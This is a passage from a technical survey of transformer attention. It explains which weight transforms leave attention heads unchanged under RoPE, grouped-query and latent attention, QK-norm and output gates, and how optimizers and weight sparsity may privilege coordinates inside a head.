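Engineers who compress the key-value cache had already found these large coordinates, which they called outlier channels. *KIVI* (2024) concludes that keys should have one rounding scale per coordinate, shared by many tokens, and values one scale per token. *KVQuant* (2024) adds that the large key coordinates are consistent across tokens only before rotation. If a plane holds (10, 1) for one token, a quarter turn makes it (−1, 10), so both coordinates need a coarse scale. Rounding keys before the rotation improved the perplexity of LLaMA-7B by 0.82 at 3 bits. *RotateKV* (2025) reports 145 per cent more rounding error when its method rounds keys after RoPE instead of before.

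*VAR-Q* (2026), which studies image and video generators, traces the outliers partly to unusually large rows of W_K. But large keys are not necessarily important. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) points out that the query multiplies any error in a key coordinate, so the effect on the score depends on both the query and the error.

A separate scale for each coordinate also cancels the effect of the free scale factor. If a plane's keys grow tenfold and its queries shrink tenfold, the keys' rounding errors grow tenfold too, but the resulting errors in the scores stay the same. The free rotation within the plane still affects these errors, so an engineer could reduce them by choosing a better angle.

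### Removing planes

The most direct test is to remove planes. In one version, Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch and left some planes unrotated. The coordinates in those planes still contributed to attention scores, but their contribution no longer depended on the distance between tokens. The table gives perplexity on held-out text from Wikipedia and from FlanV2, a collection of instructions.

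| Planes rotated | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |

Rotating only the fastest quarter of planes gives 83 per cent of the benefit of full rotation on Wikipedia and 66 per cent on FlanV2. Barbero and colleagues emphasise that leaving the slowest quarter unrotated improves on full rotation. The gain is 0.021 on Wikipedia and less than 0.001 on FlanV2. With only one figure per setting, this shows at most that models can do without rotation in those planes. They tested only an 8,192-token context and expect the benefit at longer ones.

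In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) instead removed coordinates from trained models. They argue that fast planes are useless for finding distant tokens, because over a wide range of distances the rotation can take any angle, so the contribution can have either sign. In a toy retrieval task, a head trained with RoPE gave its fast coordinates small weights, and removing them hardly raised the loss. A head trained without RoPE showed neither effect.

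They then masked coordinates in three models' retrieval heads, which fetch information from far back in the text. Each question came with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Coordinates masked, out of 128 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Fastest 16 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Fastest 32 | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
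| Slowest 16 | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| Slowest 32 | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

In Llama and OLMo, masking the slowest 16 did almost no damage when the answer was in the last document, closest to the question.

Removing both coordinates of a plane removes the same contribution in every equivalent set of weights, so this test needs no correction, unlike a test that removes only one coordinate. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, warns that models do not store coordinates in order of frequency. If a model pairs coordinates across the two halves of the vector, its last 16 stored coordinates are one coordinate from each of the 16 slowest planes.

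Bayram sorted the coordinates by frequency and removed some of them from 30 retrieval heads of OLMo 2 at once. The model then had to recall a random code hidden in about 4,000 tokens of book text, which it always did when intact. Removing the slowest 16 coordinates reduced recall to 0.885, and removing the slowest 32 reduced it to 0.175. Removing the fastest 16, or the slowest 16 from other heads in the same layers, had no effect. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 2.17 to 2.19. Slow planes also mattered in the other four models tested, although in Qwen the damage spread further and perplexity rose by 10 per cent.

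Removing 32 random coordinates left recall at 0.98, but this control is weaker than it seems. A random choice of 32 removes, on average, four whole planes and one coordinate from each of 24 others, whereas the slowest 32 coordinates make up 16 whole planes. Random sets of 16 planes would be a fairer comparison.

Bayram also ranked coordinates by the size of their rows in W_Q, a measure that Chiang and Yogatama had used for a first look. Removing the 16 coordinates with the largest rows left recall at 1.00. Row size is a poor guide because the free scale factors can put any plane at the top of the ranking. Chiang and Yogatama's other measure, a trained mask that multiplies each query coordinate by a number between 0 and 1, doesn't depend on the scale factors but does depend on the free rotation. A mask with one number per plane would remove that dependence.

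*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses the slow planes as a group to select tokens for retrieval heads without computing full scores. But the removal experiments do not establish that a retrieval head uses these planes to match a question to its answer. In the Gemma and Phi-1 heads, a slow plane holds attention on a few sink tokens by lowering the scores of all the others. Removing such a plane could scatter a head's attention even if other planes do the matching. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the plane's contributions for the sink tokens and replace its contributions for all other tokens with the average of those contributions.

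## Designs that enlarge or shrink the freedom

Many current models modify the attention layer in ways that change which M and N are free. Some share keys and values across several heads, which ties those heads' transforms together. Others insert an operation, such as a normalisation or a gate, between two weight matrices, and only the transforms that pass through that operation remain free.

### Grouped-query attention

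Grouped-query attention (GQA) shrinks the key-value cache by dividing the query heads into groups that each share one W_K and one W_V. Each query head keeps its own W_Q, softmax and block of W_O. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) defines multi-query attention as the case with a single group.

Heads that share keys must also share M. Suppose two heads in a group have the queries (1, 2) and (0, 1) and share the key (3, 1), so their scores before the division by √d_h are 5 and 1. The earlier M, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), changes the key to (3, −2). If M is applied only to head 1's query, head 1's score stays at 5 but head 2's becomes −2. Applying M to head 2's query as well changes that query to (1, 1) and returns its score to 1. Heads that share values must likewise share N, and each head's block of W_O must undo it.

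*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* concludes that G groups leave G d_h² free numbers in the queries and keys, compared with H d_h² for H separate heads, and that no other transforms exist. The uniqueness theorems support this. Copying the shared weights to every head gives an ordinary layer, in which each head has its own M. But the copies within a group must stay equal, so the group's heads must use the same M.

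For Llama 2 70B, which has 64 query heads, 8 groups and d_h = 128, the paper gives 131,072 free numbers per layer instead of 1,048,576. This count leaves out RoPE, which the model also uses. With RoPE, the paper's formula for the combination, G d_h, gives only 1,024 for queries and keys, while values and outputs still have 131,072. Wang and Wang's formula for RoPE models uses one set of transforms per head, so a grouped model needs one set per group instead.

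Heads that share keys remain distinct because their queries and attention patterns differ. The groups are also canonical, since the heads in each group read their keys from the same subspace of the residual stream. We can reorder the groups, or the heads within a group, but we cannot move a head to another group.

GQA also makes some comparisons between heads meaningful. If two heads are in the same group and one's query is twice the other's at some position, this holds in every equivalent set of weights. If the heads had separate keys, it would depend on the choice of coordinates.

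*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) studies Qwen2-0.5B, which has 14 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, by repeating the shared key and value weights for each query head. This gives the correct query-key and value-output matrices, but heads in the same group then have identical key subspaces because of the architecture, whatever the model has learned.

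### Latent attention and weight absorption

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, compresses the information for keys and values into one latent vector per token, c_j = W_D x_j. Each head h has two matrices that rebuild its key and value:

k_j^h = W_UK^h c_j and v_j^h = W_UV^h c_j

In the version that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, a layer has 128 heads of dimension 128 and a latent vector of length 512. Rebuilding the keys of all heads for one earlier token would take about 8.4 million multiplications. The model can avoid this by regrouping the product:

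q_i^h · (W_UK^h c_j) = ((W_UK^h)^T q_i^h) · c_j

The right-hand side is the dot product of a longer query, of length 512, directly with the stored latent vector. For example, if a head of dimension 1 has W_UK = (1, 1, 3), the latent vector (1, 2, 0) gives the key 3, and a query of 2 gives the score 6. The longer query is 2 × (1, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 6), and its dot product with (1, 2, 0) is also 6.

This step is called weight absorption, because W_UK can be multiplied into the query weights in advance. It uses the same fact as the free transform M, that the scores depend only on the query-key product and not on its factors. M keeps queries and keys at length 128, whereas absorption lengthens them to 512. The model can also multiply W_UV into W_O, average the latent vectors and apply the combined matrix once. (Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*,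 have W_UV merging with the query weights instead, which must be a slip, since values never meet queries.)

RoPE would block absorption for the keys. The score would be (R_Δ q_i^h) · (W_UK^h c_j), and the longer query would become (W_UK^h)^T R_Δ q_i^h, which differs at every distance. DeepSeek therefore leaves the rebuilt keys unrotated and adds a rotated key of length 64, which the layer computes from x_j and all heads share. Each head has a matching rotated query. With C for the unrotated parts and R for the rotated ones, the score is

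s_ij = (q_i^C · k_j^C + (R_Δ q_i^R) · k_j^R) / √192

The cache holds 576 numbers per token in each layer. Ordinary attention with the same heads would need 32,768.

In the unrotated part, each head can use any invertible M, and its values can use any invertible N. In the rotated part, the heads share one key, so the layer has one angle and one scale factor for each of the 32 planes. No transform can mix the two parts, because their coordinates turn at different rates. The function therefore determines how much of each score comes from the unrotated part, which does not depend on distance, and how much comes from each rotary plane.

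If nothing came between W_D and the matrices that use c_j, any invertible 512 × 512 matrix could be applied to the latent vector without changing the layer's output, provided that every head compensated for it. DeepSeek-V3 applies RMSNorm to the latent vector, which reduces this freedom to rotations and reflections, apart from an overall scale that the normalisation removes. Angles between latent vectors are therefore meaningful once the learned gains have been multiplied into the next matrices. An analyst can also compare what two heads attend to by comparing their absorbed queries.

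DeepSeek reported that MLA performed better than ordinary multi-head attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising because MLA compresses keys and values. They suggest that the separate rotated key is responsible, but know of no ablation that tests this. Another possible explanation is the length of the queries and keys, which in DeepSeek-V2 are 1.5 times as long as the values.

### Partial rotation

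A simpler design rotates only the first r coordinates of each query and key. By the commutation rule, M cannot mix a rotated plane with any other coordinates, but it can be any invertible matrix on the unrotated coordinates. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of small bilingual models, uses heads with 128, 64 or no rotated coordinates. Before accounting for normalisation, M has 128 free numbers with full rotation, 4,160 with half rotation and 16,384 with none.

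This freedom can also differ between layers of the same model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that repeats a block of four attention layers. Three use RoPE and attend only to nearby tokens, while the fourth attends to the whole text without any position encoding. An analysis by rotary planes applies to only three quarters of the layers, because the fourth layer in each block has no such planes.

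Partial rotation also limits what engineers need to adjust for longer texts. To extend DeepSeek-V3's context window from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek changed the rotation only in the shared key and trained the model further.

### Normalised queries and keys

Query-key normalisation (QK-norm) rescales each query and key, usually with RMSNorm, before taking their dot product. Its main purpose is to stabilise training. *The novelty exposed* (2026) quotes the Qwen3 report, which says that Qwen3 introduces QK-norm for this reason and removes the query, key and value biases used in Qwen2. OLMo 2 and Trinity Large also use QK-norm.

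Leave out learned gains and rotation for the moment. RMSNorm gives every query and key the length √d_h, so the score depends only on the angle between them:

s_ij = √d_h cos(q_i, k_j)

In the earlier example, the M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) left the dot product at 5 but reduced the cosine from 0.71 to 0.38. With QK-norm, the score falls from 1.00 to 0.54, so this M is no longer free.

To find the matrices that are, replace every q with Mq and every k with M′k. Orthogonal queries and keys must stay orthogonal, which requires M^T M′ = cI for some number c. The cosines then stay the same only if

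‖Mq‖ ‖M′k‖ = c ‖q‖ ‖k‖

for every q and k. Since q and k can vary separately, M must stretch all queries by the same factor, and M′ must stretch all keys by the same factor. So M is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, times a scale factor, and M′ is the same rotation with its own scale factor. The two factors need not be inverses, because the normalisation removes both. (In practice, implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so this is very slightly inexact.)

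With d_h = 128, the free rotations have 8,128 dimensions, about half as many as the invertible matrices. The cosine between two keys becomes the same in every allowed basis. The keys' original lengths have no effect on the layer.

If the model applies RoPE after the normalisation, M must also commute with the rotations. The remaining freedom is one angle per plane and the two overall scale factors. The planes can no longer be scaled separately, because stretching one plane changes the length of the whole vector and therefore its normalisation. This makes the share of a query's length in each plane canonical, so plots of query length by plane, like those of Barbero and colleagues for Gemma, would be easier to interpret in such a model.

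#### Learned gains

Many implementations multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned gain. *Does the Mixer Matter?* does this separately for queries and keys, before the rotation. Without RoPE, the score depends only on the product g_a of the two gains for each coordinate a:

s_ij = Σ_a g_a q̄_a k̄_a / √d_h

where q̄ and k̄ are the normalised vectors. Suppose d_h = 2 and the products are (3, 1). If the query and key both equal (√2, 0), the sum is 6. If both equal (0, √2), it is 2. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees changes the first pair to (1, 1) and the second to (−1, 1). Both sums are now g_1 + g_2, so no choice of gains can restore 6 and 2.

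If the products all differ in size, the normalised coordinates can only change order or sign. The gains single out individual query and key coordinates, which neither the dot product nor RMSNorm does by itself. If some products are equal in size, rotations among those coordinates leave the scores unchanged, and if they are nearly equal, the rotations change the scores only slightly.

With RoPE, the coordinates must also stay in their planes. If the two query gains in a plane differ in size, or the two key gains do, the only changes of basis still allowed there are quarter turns and sign changes. Multiplying both query gains in a plane by some factor and dividing both key gains by the same factor still leaves the attention scores unchanged, so an analyst should measure lengths and angles after the normalisation but before the gains.

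### Gates on head outputs

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested an addition on the value side. Just before W_O, their layer multiplies each head's averaged value r_i by a gate:

output at i = W_O (σ(W_G x_i) ⊙ r_i)

Here W_G is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, which gives numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. An elementwise gate has a separate value for each coordinate of r_i, while a headwise gate has one value for the whole head.

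A headwise gate is a single number, so it commutes with any N and leaves the full value-output freedom. An elementwise gate reduces that freedom. Suppose the gate is almost (1, 0), so it removes the second coordinate. It changes (1.5, 1) to (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 2) to (0.5, 0). If N first adds the second coordinate to the first, the two vectors become (2.5, 1) and (2.5, 2). The gate then sends both to (2.5, 0), and no output matrix can separate them again.

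With an elementwise gate, two kinds of transform still leave the layer's output unchanged. We can reorder the coordinates together with their gates, and we can multiply a value coordinate by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of W_O by it. With d_h = 128, that leaves 128 continuous free parameters instead of 16,384, provided that the gates vary independently. If two coordinates always had equal gates, N could still mix them, just as it could mix the values of two heads with identical attention patterns.

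Elementwise gates therefore privilege the value coordinates, so it is reasonable to ask what a single coordinate, such as the 12th, represents. In a model with GQA, the heads in a group share values, so any reordering of the coordinates must be the same for all of them. Bento and Seabra rotate values for low-precision storage without adding computation. Elementwise gates prevent this, because the model would have to undo the rotation before the gate each time it ran.

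With either kind of gate, the value bias's contribution varies with x_i, so the output bias can no longer replace it.

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token, on 400 billion tokens. The table lists the perplexity for each change and the value-output transforms that the change leaves free.

| Change | Free N | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | 6.026 |
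| Elementwise gate on head outputs | Reorderings and rescalings | 5.761 |
| Headwise gate on head outputs | Any invertible matrix | 5.792 |
| Elementwise gate on values | Reorderings and rescalings | 5.820 |
| RMSNorm on each head's output | Rotations, reflections and overall scaling | 5.847 |
| Constant learned factor per coordinate | Any invertible matrix | 5.917 |
| SiLU activation on head outputs | Reorderings | 5.975 |

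Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to nonlinearity, because a gate prevents W_V and W_O from merging into one linear map. In support, they note that a gate after W_O hardly helped, with a perplexity of 6.017. But nonlinearity can't explain why the constant factor improved perplexity by 0.109. We can multiply that factor into W_O, so the layer can compute the same functions as before. The improvement must come from a change in how the model trains or from variation between runs. SiLU, which does add a nonlinearity, improved perplexity by only 0.051.

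They also point to sparsity. Gate values averaged 0.116 for elementwise gates and 0.172 for headwise ones, so the gates suppress most of what the heads would otherwise write. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 per cent to 4.8 per cent with elementwise gates and 7.3 per cent with headwise ones. A head that has nothing useful to write can close its gate instead of attending to a sink token. The slow planes that hold attention on sinks in Gemma and Phi-1 may therefore matter less in gated models.

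In this experiment the headwise gate achieved 88 per cent of the elementwise gate's improvement without privileging any coordinates. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, it achieved only 38 per cent. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested headwise gates combined with QK-norm at 1.2 billion parameters and found no significant difference from its baseline. The benefit may therefore depend on scale or training.

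### Current models combine these designs

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the attention designs of eleven high-performing open-weight models as of 22 September 2026. K2-Horizon uses GQA throughout. One layer in four uses gated GQA in Qwen3.8 and gated MLA in Kimi K3. The other layers in these two models are recurrent, meaning they carry information forward in a running state, so the results for softmax heads do not automatically apply to them.

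When a model combines several designs, a transform must be compatible with all of them. In Trinity Large's layers without position encoding, any M would be allowed if there were no other constraints. But GQA makes each group share one M, QK-norm restricts M to a rotation or reflection with overall scaling, and unequal gains would restrict it further to reorderings and sign changes. Trinity Large also gates its head outputs. Before interpreting value coordinates in this model, Qwen3.8 or Kimi K3, an analyst should check whether the gates are elementwise.

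The table gives the effect of each design on its own. "As before" means that the design adds no restriction of its own.

| Design | Surviving query-key transforms | Surviving value-output transforms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads, no rotation | Any invertible M per head | Any invertible N per head | GPT-2 |
| RoPE | One angle and one scale factor per plane | As before | LLaMA 7B |
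| Grouped-query attention | As before, but one M per group | As before, but one N per group | Llama 2 70B, Qwen2, K2-Horizon |
| Latent attention with a separate rotated key | Unrotated part: any invertible M per head. Rotated part: one angle and one scale factor per plane, shared by all heads | Any invertible N per head | DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Partial rotation | Rotated part: one angle and one scale factor per plane. Unrotated part: any invertible matrix | As before | Half-rotated models in *Does the Mixer Matter?* |
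| QK-norm, equal gains | Rotations and reflections, with separate overall scaling of queries and keys; with RoPE, one angle per plane and the same overall scaling | As before | Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Trinity Large, if their gains are equal |
| QK-norm, unequal gains | Reorderings, sign changes and overall scaling; with RoPE, quarter turns within planes instead of general reorderings | As before | The same models, if their gains differ |
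| Headwise output gate | As before | As before | Headwise test models of Qiu and colleagues |
| Elementwise output gate | As before | Reorderings and rescalings of coordinates | Elementwise test models of Qiu and colleagues |

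## What training adds to the free coordinates

Free transforms change the weights without changing the function they compute, but training need not make all the resulting sets of weights equally likely. Training starts from random weights and updates them by a fixed rule, which may treat some coordinates inside a head differently from others.

We can test whether training favours particular coordinates by rotating a head's queries and keys before training and undoing the rotation afterwards. Suppose this always gives the same weights as training without the rotation, and the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, which favour no direction. Then every rotated version of the trained head is equally likely, so training cannot systematically single out any coordinate.

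### Gradient descent and weight decay

Plain gradient descent passes this check. In a head without RoPE or biases, the loss depends on W_Q and W_K only through W_QK. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W_QK, the gradients are W_K G^T for W_Q and W_Q G for W_K. Multiplying both W_Q and W_K by a rotation R leaves G unchanged and multiplies both gradients by R, so every step rotates with the weights. Stretching breaks this pattern because the gradients shrink where the weights grow, as with Kim's rescalings.

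*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* uses these gradients to show that, in the limit of very small steps, gradient descent never changes

D = W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T

because both products change at the same rate, −(W_K G^T W_Q^T + W_Q G W_K^T). If W_Q and W_K are single numbers that start at 3 and 1, the difference of their squares stays at 8 throughout training. Any imbalance between queries and keys in the random starting weights therefore survives.

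Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, removes the imbalance. For a fixed W_QK, the sum depends on the free transform M as follows:

‖M W_Q‖² + ‖M^-T W_K‖² = tr(P W_Q W_Q^T) + tr(P^-1 W_K W_K^T), with P = M^T M

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. If the current weights already give the smallest sum, a small change from P = I to P = I + εS, with S symmetric, cannot change it to first order. So tr(SD) must be zero for every symmetric S, which requires D = 0. The condition is also sufficient, because the sum is convex in P. For two numbers whose product is 6, the choice 6 and 1 has a sum of squares of 37, while the balanced choice, √6 and √6, has the minimum of 12.

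Weight decay leaves every rotation free, because M and RM give the same P. If W_QK has the singular value decomposition U Σ V^T, with only its d_h largest singular values kept in Σ, then the balanced factors are

W_Q = R Σ^(1/2) U^T and W_K = R Σ^(1/2) V^T

for any rotation or reflection R. In a head of dimension 2 with singular values 9 and 1, one choice of R gives W_Q rows of length 3 and 1, and another gives two rows of length 2.24. The squared lengths add up to 10 either way, so weight decay has no preference between them.

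By the same argument, weight decay balances values against outputs, giving W_V W_V^T = W_O^T W_O. With RoPE, M can only stretch each plane uniformly, so weight decay makes the sum of squared query weights equal the sum of squared key weights within each plane. If training ran long enough to reach this balance, it would fix the free scale factors that complicate measurements of plane usage.

### Adam depends on the coordinates

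Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the same amount, and only the signs of the gradients matter. For two weights with gradient (3, 1), the step is proportional to (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign. If we rotate the coordinates 45 degrees anticlockwise, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and the step is again (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from the original step.

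In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus describe the same check for a whole network, which is to rotate the parameters, train, and then undo the rotation. Gradient descent yields the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam yields a different one. The only rotations and reflections that leave Adam's result unchanged are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. Adam could therefore make a head's coordinates stand out, but this argument does not establish that it does, or by how much.

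The best precedent is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed its extreme coordinates to Adam after ruling out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision. Adam also trains the query, key and value weights, so a similar effect inside heads is plausible. Its size may differ, though, because every layer reads from and writes to the same stream coordinates, whereas a key coordinate matters only to one head's queries and keys.

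*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* compares how far different optimisers move along the free directions when training the small Shakespeare GPT for 5,000 steps. Plain gradient descent kept the size of D constant, and adding weight decay slowly reduced it. AdamW, a version of Adam with built-in weight decay, changed D substantially. Queries grew relative to keys in some heads and shrank in others, with the largest changes in the first layer.

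The experiment also measured the share of each update that lay in directions with no effect on W_QK. For a random update, this share would average 1/(2H), where H is the number of heads. The share stayed well below that level under gradient descent and came closest to it under AdamW. Weight decay had little time to restore balance, because at the base learning rate it shrank the weights by only 0.01 per cent per step. Over the whole run, that could remove at most 63 per cent of an existing imbalance.

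In another run, the experimenter rebalanced the AdamW weights every 200 steps by resetting D to zero without changing W_QK. The overall loss did not change, so the imbalance seems harmless. These results don't show whether Adam favours particular coordinates, because rotating queries and keys together leaves the size of D unchanged, and the experimenter chose the rotation closest to the existing weights when rebalancing.

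Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, removes the part of each update that only rotates a head's internal coordinates, and replaces Adam's separate scaling of each weight with a version designed to respect rotations. Shirodkar tested the removal step on a one-block transformer that learns addition modulo 113, with the starting weights and data order fixed. Switching the step on or off moved the query weights by 0.122 along the free rotations, six times as far as a coarser correction did. This number measures the effect of the correction, not how far ordinary Adam drifts or whether it drifts towards special coordinates.

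### Muon respects rotations

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average Z of past gradients, decomposes it as Z = U Σ V^T, and uses U V^T as the update, which is Z with every nonzero singular value set to 1. If we rotate the head's coordinates by R, Z becomes RZ = (RU) Σ V^T and the update becomes R U V^T, the original update rotated by R. In practice Muon approximates U V^T by repeated matrix multiplication, and each step also commutes with R.

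Muon therefore passes the rotation check, and with Gaussian starting weights it should not single out any coordinate inside a head. It fails the same check for stretches, because it discards the sizes of the singular values. The variant NorMuon also rescales each row of the update separately, which Shirodkar points out makes the result depend on the coordinates again.

Software can apply Muon to each head's W_Q separately or to one matrix that stacks the W_Q of all heads. In both cases, rotating each head separately rotates its update in the same way, since the separate rotations together form one large rotation of the stacked matrix. But stacking makes each head's update depend on the other heads' gradients.

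Suppose two heads of dimension 1 read from a stream of dimension 2, and their averaged gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Muon applied to each head separately only normalises the lengths, which gives (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Muon applied to the stacked matrix also makes the rows orthogonal, which gives (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). Stacked Muon commutes with rotations that mix heads, although these rotations change what the layer computes. The division into heads therefore influences stacked Muon's updates only through the gradients, whereas per-head Muon builds it into the update rule.

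Shirodkar also trained eight-layer RoPE models on modular arithmetic with Muon. This task often produces grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it generalises to new ones. The table gives results for three random seeds per method.

| Method | Final accuracy | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Muon | 0.867 | 1 of 3 |
| Muon with a modified orthogonalisation step | 0.937 | 2 of 3 |
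| The same, with all query-key rotations removed from updates | 0.955 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, with only rotations inside rotary planes removed | 0.977 | 3 of 3 |

The last two methods differ only in which query-key rotations they remove. In a RoPE head of dimension 128, only 64 independent rotations are free, one for each plane. The general correction removes 8,128, so it also blocks many changes that would affect the function. Matching the correction to the planes raised accuracy by 0.022 and halved the variation between seeds, which is consistent with the blocked changes being useful.

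This evidence is modest because it comes from three seeds. More than half of the total gain came from the modified orthogonalisation step, before any correction for rotations. Both corrections also removed rotations of values and outputs, which are all free, and this may explain the change from 0.937 to 0.955. Since Muon already behaves the same way in any rotated basis, none of these gains can come from removing a dependence on coordinates. In a smaller experiment, Shirodkar traced the faster grokking on Muon to extra weight decay that the correction adds. Plain Muon with matching decay grokked after 4,120 steps and the corrected version after 4,160, compared with 5,080 for plain Muon without the extra decay.

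### Sparse weights favour particular coordinates

A sparsity penalty directly favours some coordinates over others. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) differ by a rotation and have the same sum of squares. But the first has one nonzero weight and the second has two, and their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.41 respectively. Penalising the number of nonzero weights or the sum of absolute values therefore favours the first vector.

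In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) impose sparsity as a hard limit instead of a penalty. After each AdamW step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, and they tighten the limit gradually during training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models predict Python code, and most have heads of dimension 16.

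For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. Their basic units, called nodes, include single query, key and value coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels.

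One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects a quotation mark, and the sign of another gives its type. A head in a later layer reads the first signal into key coordinate 1 and the second into value coordinate 0. At the end of the string, the matching query coordinate has a constant positive value, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

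Another circuit counts nested brackets. One value coordinate is active at every opening bracket, and the head averages it over the preceding text to estimate the nesting depth. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, so the description of the coordinate predicted behaviour outside the original task. Other circuits are less simple. Tracking the type of a variable takes four query-key channels and three value channels across two heads, and some nodes in the string-closing circuit have other roles elsewhere in the training text.

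However, weight sparsity is only one cause here. The models also apply a function that keeps the largest quarter of the coordinates and sets the rest to zero, separately for queries, keys and values. If it kept one coordinate out of two, it would turn (3, 1) into (3, 0). But if we rotate (3, 1) by 45 degrees, apply the function and rotate back, we get (2, 2). Because the results differ, most rotations are no longer free, and only reorderings, sign changes and overall rescaling remain. The architecture itself thus privileges the channels, much as elementwise gates do for values. To isolate the effect of sparse weights, one would have to train models without this function and look for equally simple channels.

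Evidence about single weights has a similar limit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a short rule for where each removal would change the predictions. The rule held reliably on new text for 9.6 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights in a sparse model and 1.5 per cent in an ordinary model with the same architecture. But they sampled only MLP weights, where the activation function already privileges a basis.

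### Comparing a head with rotated copies of itself

None of these experiments compares the coordinates of an ordinary trained head with random rotations of them. That comparison would directly test whether training privileges the coordinates, and it needs no retraining.

For the values, an experimenter would run a trained model on a large body of text, record one head's values, and measure how heavy-tailed each coordinate is. Kurtosis is a suitable measure. It is the average fourth power of a coordinate's deviation from its mean, divided by its squared variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution and is much larger for a coordinate that is usually near zero and occasionally large. The experimenter would then randomly rotate the same values many times, measuring the kurtosis each time. If training had singled out the stored coordinates, their average kurtosis should lie far outside the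 range of averages for the rotated values.

A random rotation could greatly reduce the kurtosis of a head's value coordinates. Suppose a head has 64 independent value coordinates, each switched on for one token in 100. Each then has a kurtosis of about 98. After a random rotation, every new coordinate mixes all 64, and the average kurtosis falls to about 7. If the stored coordinates were themselves a random mixture, a further rotation would make little difference on average.

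For queries and keys in a RoPE model, the random rotations must stay within the rotary planes. Otherwise they would mix fast and slow planes, and the massive values that cluster in slow planes could make the stored coordinates look special even if training had favoured no direction inside a plane. Random stretches are also a poor comparison, because weight decay already penalises some stretches more than others.

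A coordinate can have heavy tails without having a recognisable meaning. In a second version of the test, people or a language model would describe when each coordinate is large, without knowing which coordinates were rotated, and the descriptions would be scored on new text. Repeating both versions on models trained with Adam and with Muon would test whether Adam's separate scaling of each weight produces the structure. If it does, the structure should weaken or vanish under Muon. Another check would be to compare two separately trained models. If both favour the same set of directions, the rotation that best aligns their heads should be close to a reordering of the coordinates with sign changes.

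### Claims about a checkpoint

Suppose the test succeeds for some ordinary model, and value coordinate 12 of one head encodes the type of quotation mark. This is a fact about a checkpoint, one stored set of trained weights. An analyst can use it to find the relevant weights, or remove the coordinate to see whether the model still closes strings correctly.

The result of that removal also holds in every equivalent set of weights, as long as the analyst transforms the intervention too. If Π is the matrix that sets coordinate 12 to zero, the matching intervention after a free transform N is N Π N^-1, which removes the same content but usually involves many coordinates. The function alone gives no reason to prefer this way of dividing the head's values over the infinitely many others. That reason comes from the training process, and, as Yao and colleagues argue, a claim about that process has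 to hold across seeds and training runs.

If an engineer rotates a released model's value vectors for low-precision storage, as in GaugeQuant, an existing catalogue of what each value coordinate represents no longer applies unless the analyst knows the rotation and can undo it.

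## Units smaller than a head: coordinates and singular directions

One head can match tokens by several criteria and write several kinds of information, so analysts often want a smaller unit. Some treat the stored coordinates of queries, keys and values as the parts of a head. Others compute singular directions from W_QK and W_OV. In a standard head without RoPE, changes of basis that leave the head's computation unchanged can alter most findings about single coordinates, but not the singular directions. The singular directions depend on other choices, and only experiments can show whether trained heads use them.

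### The neuron view

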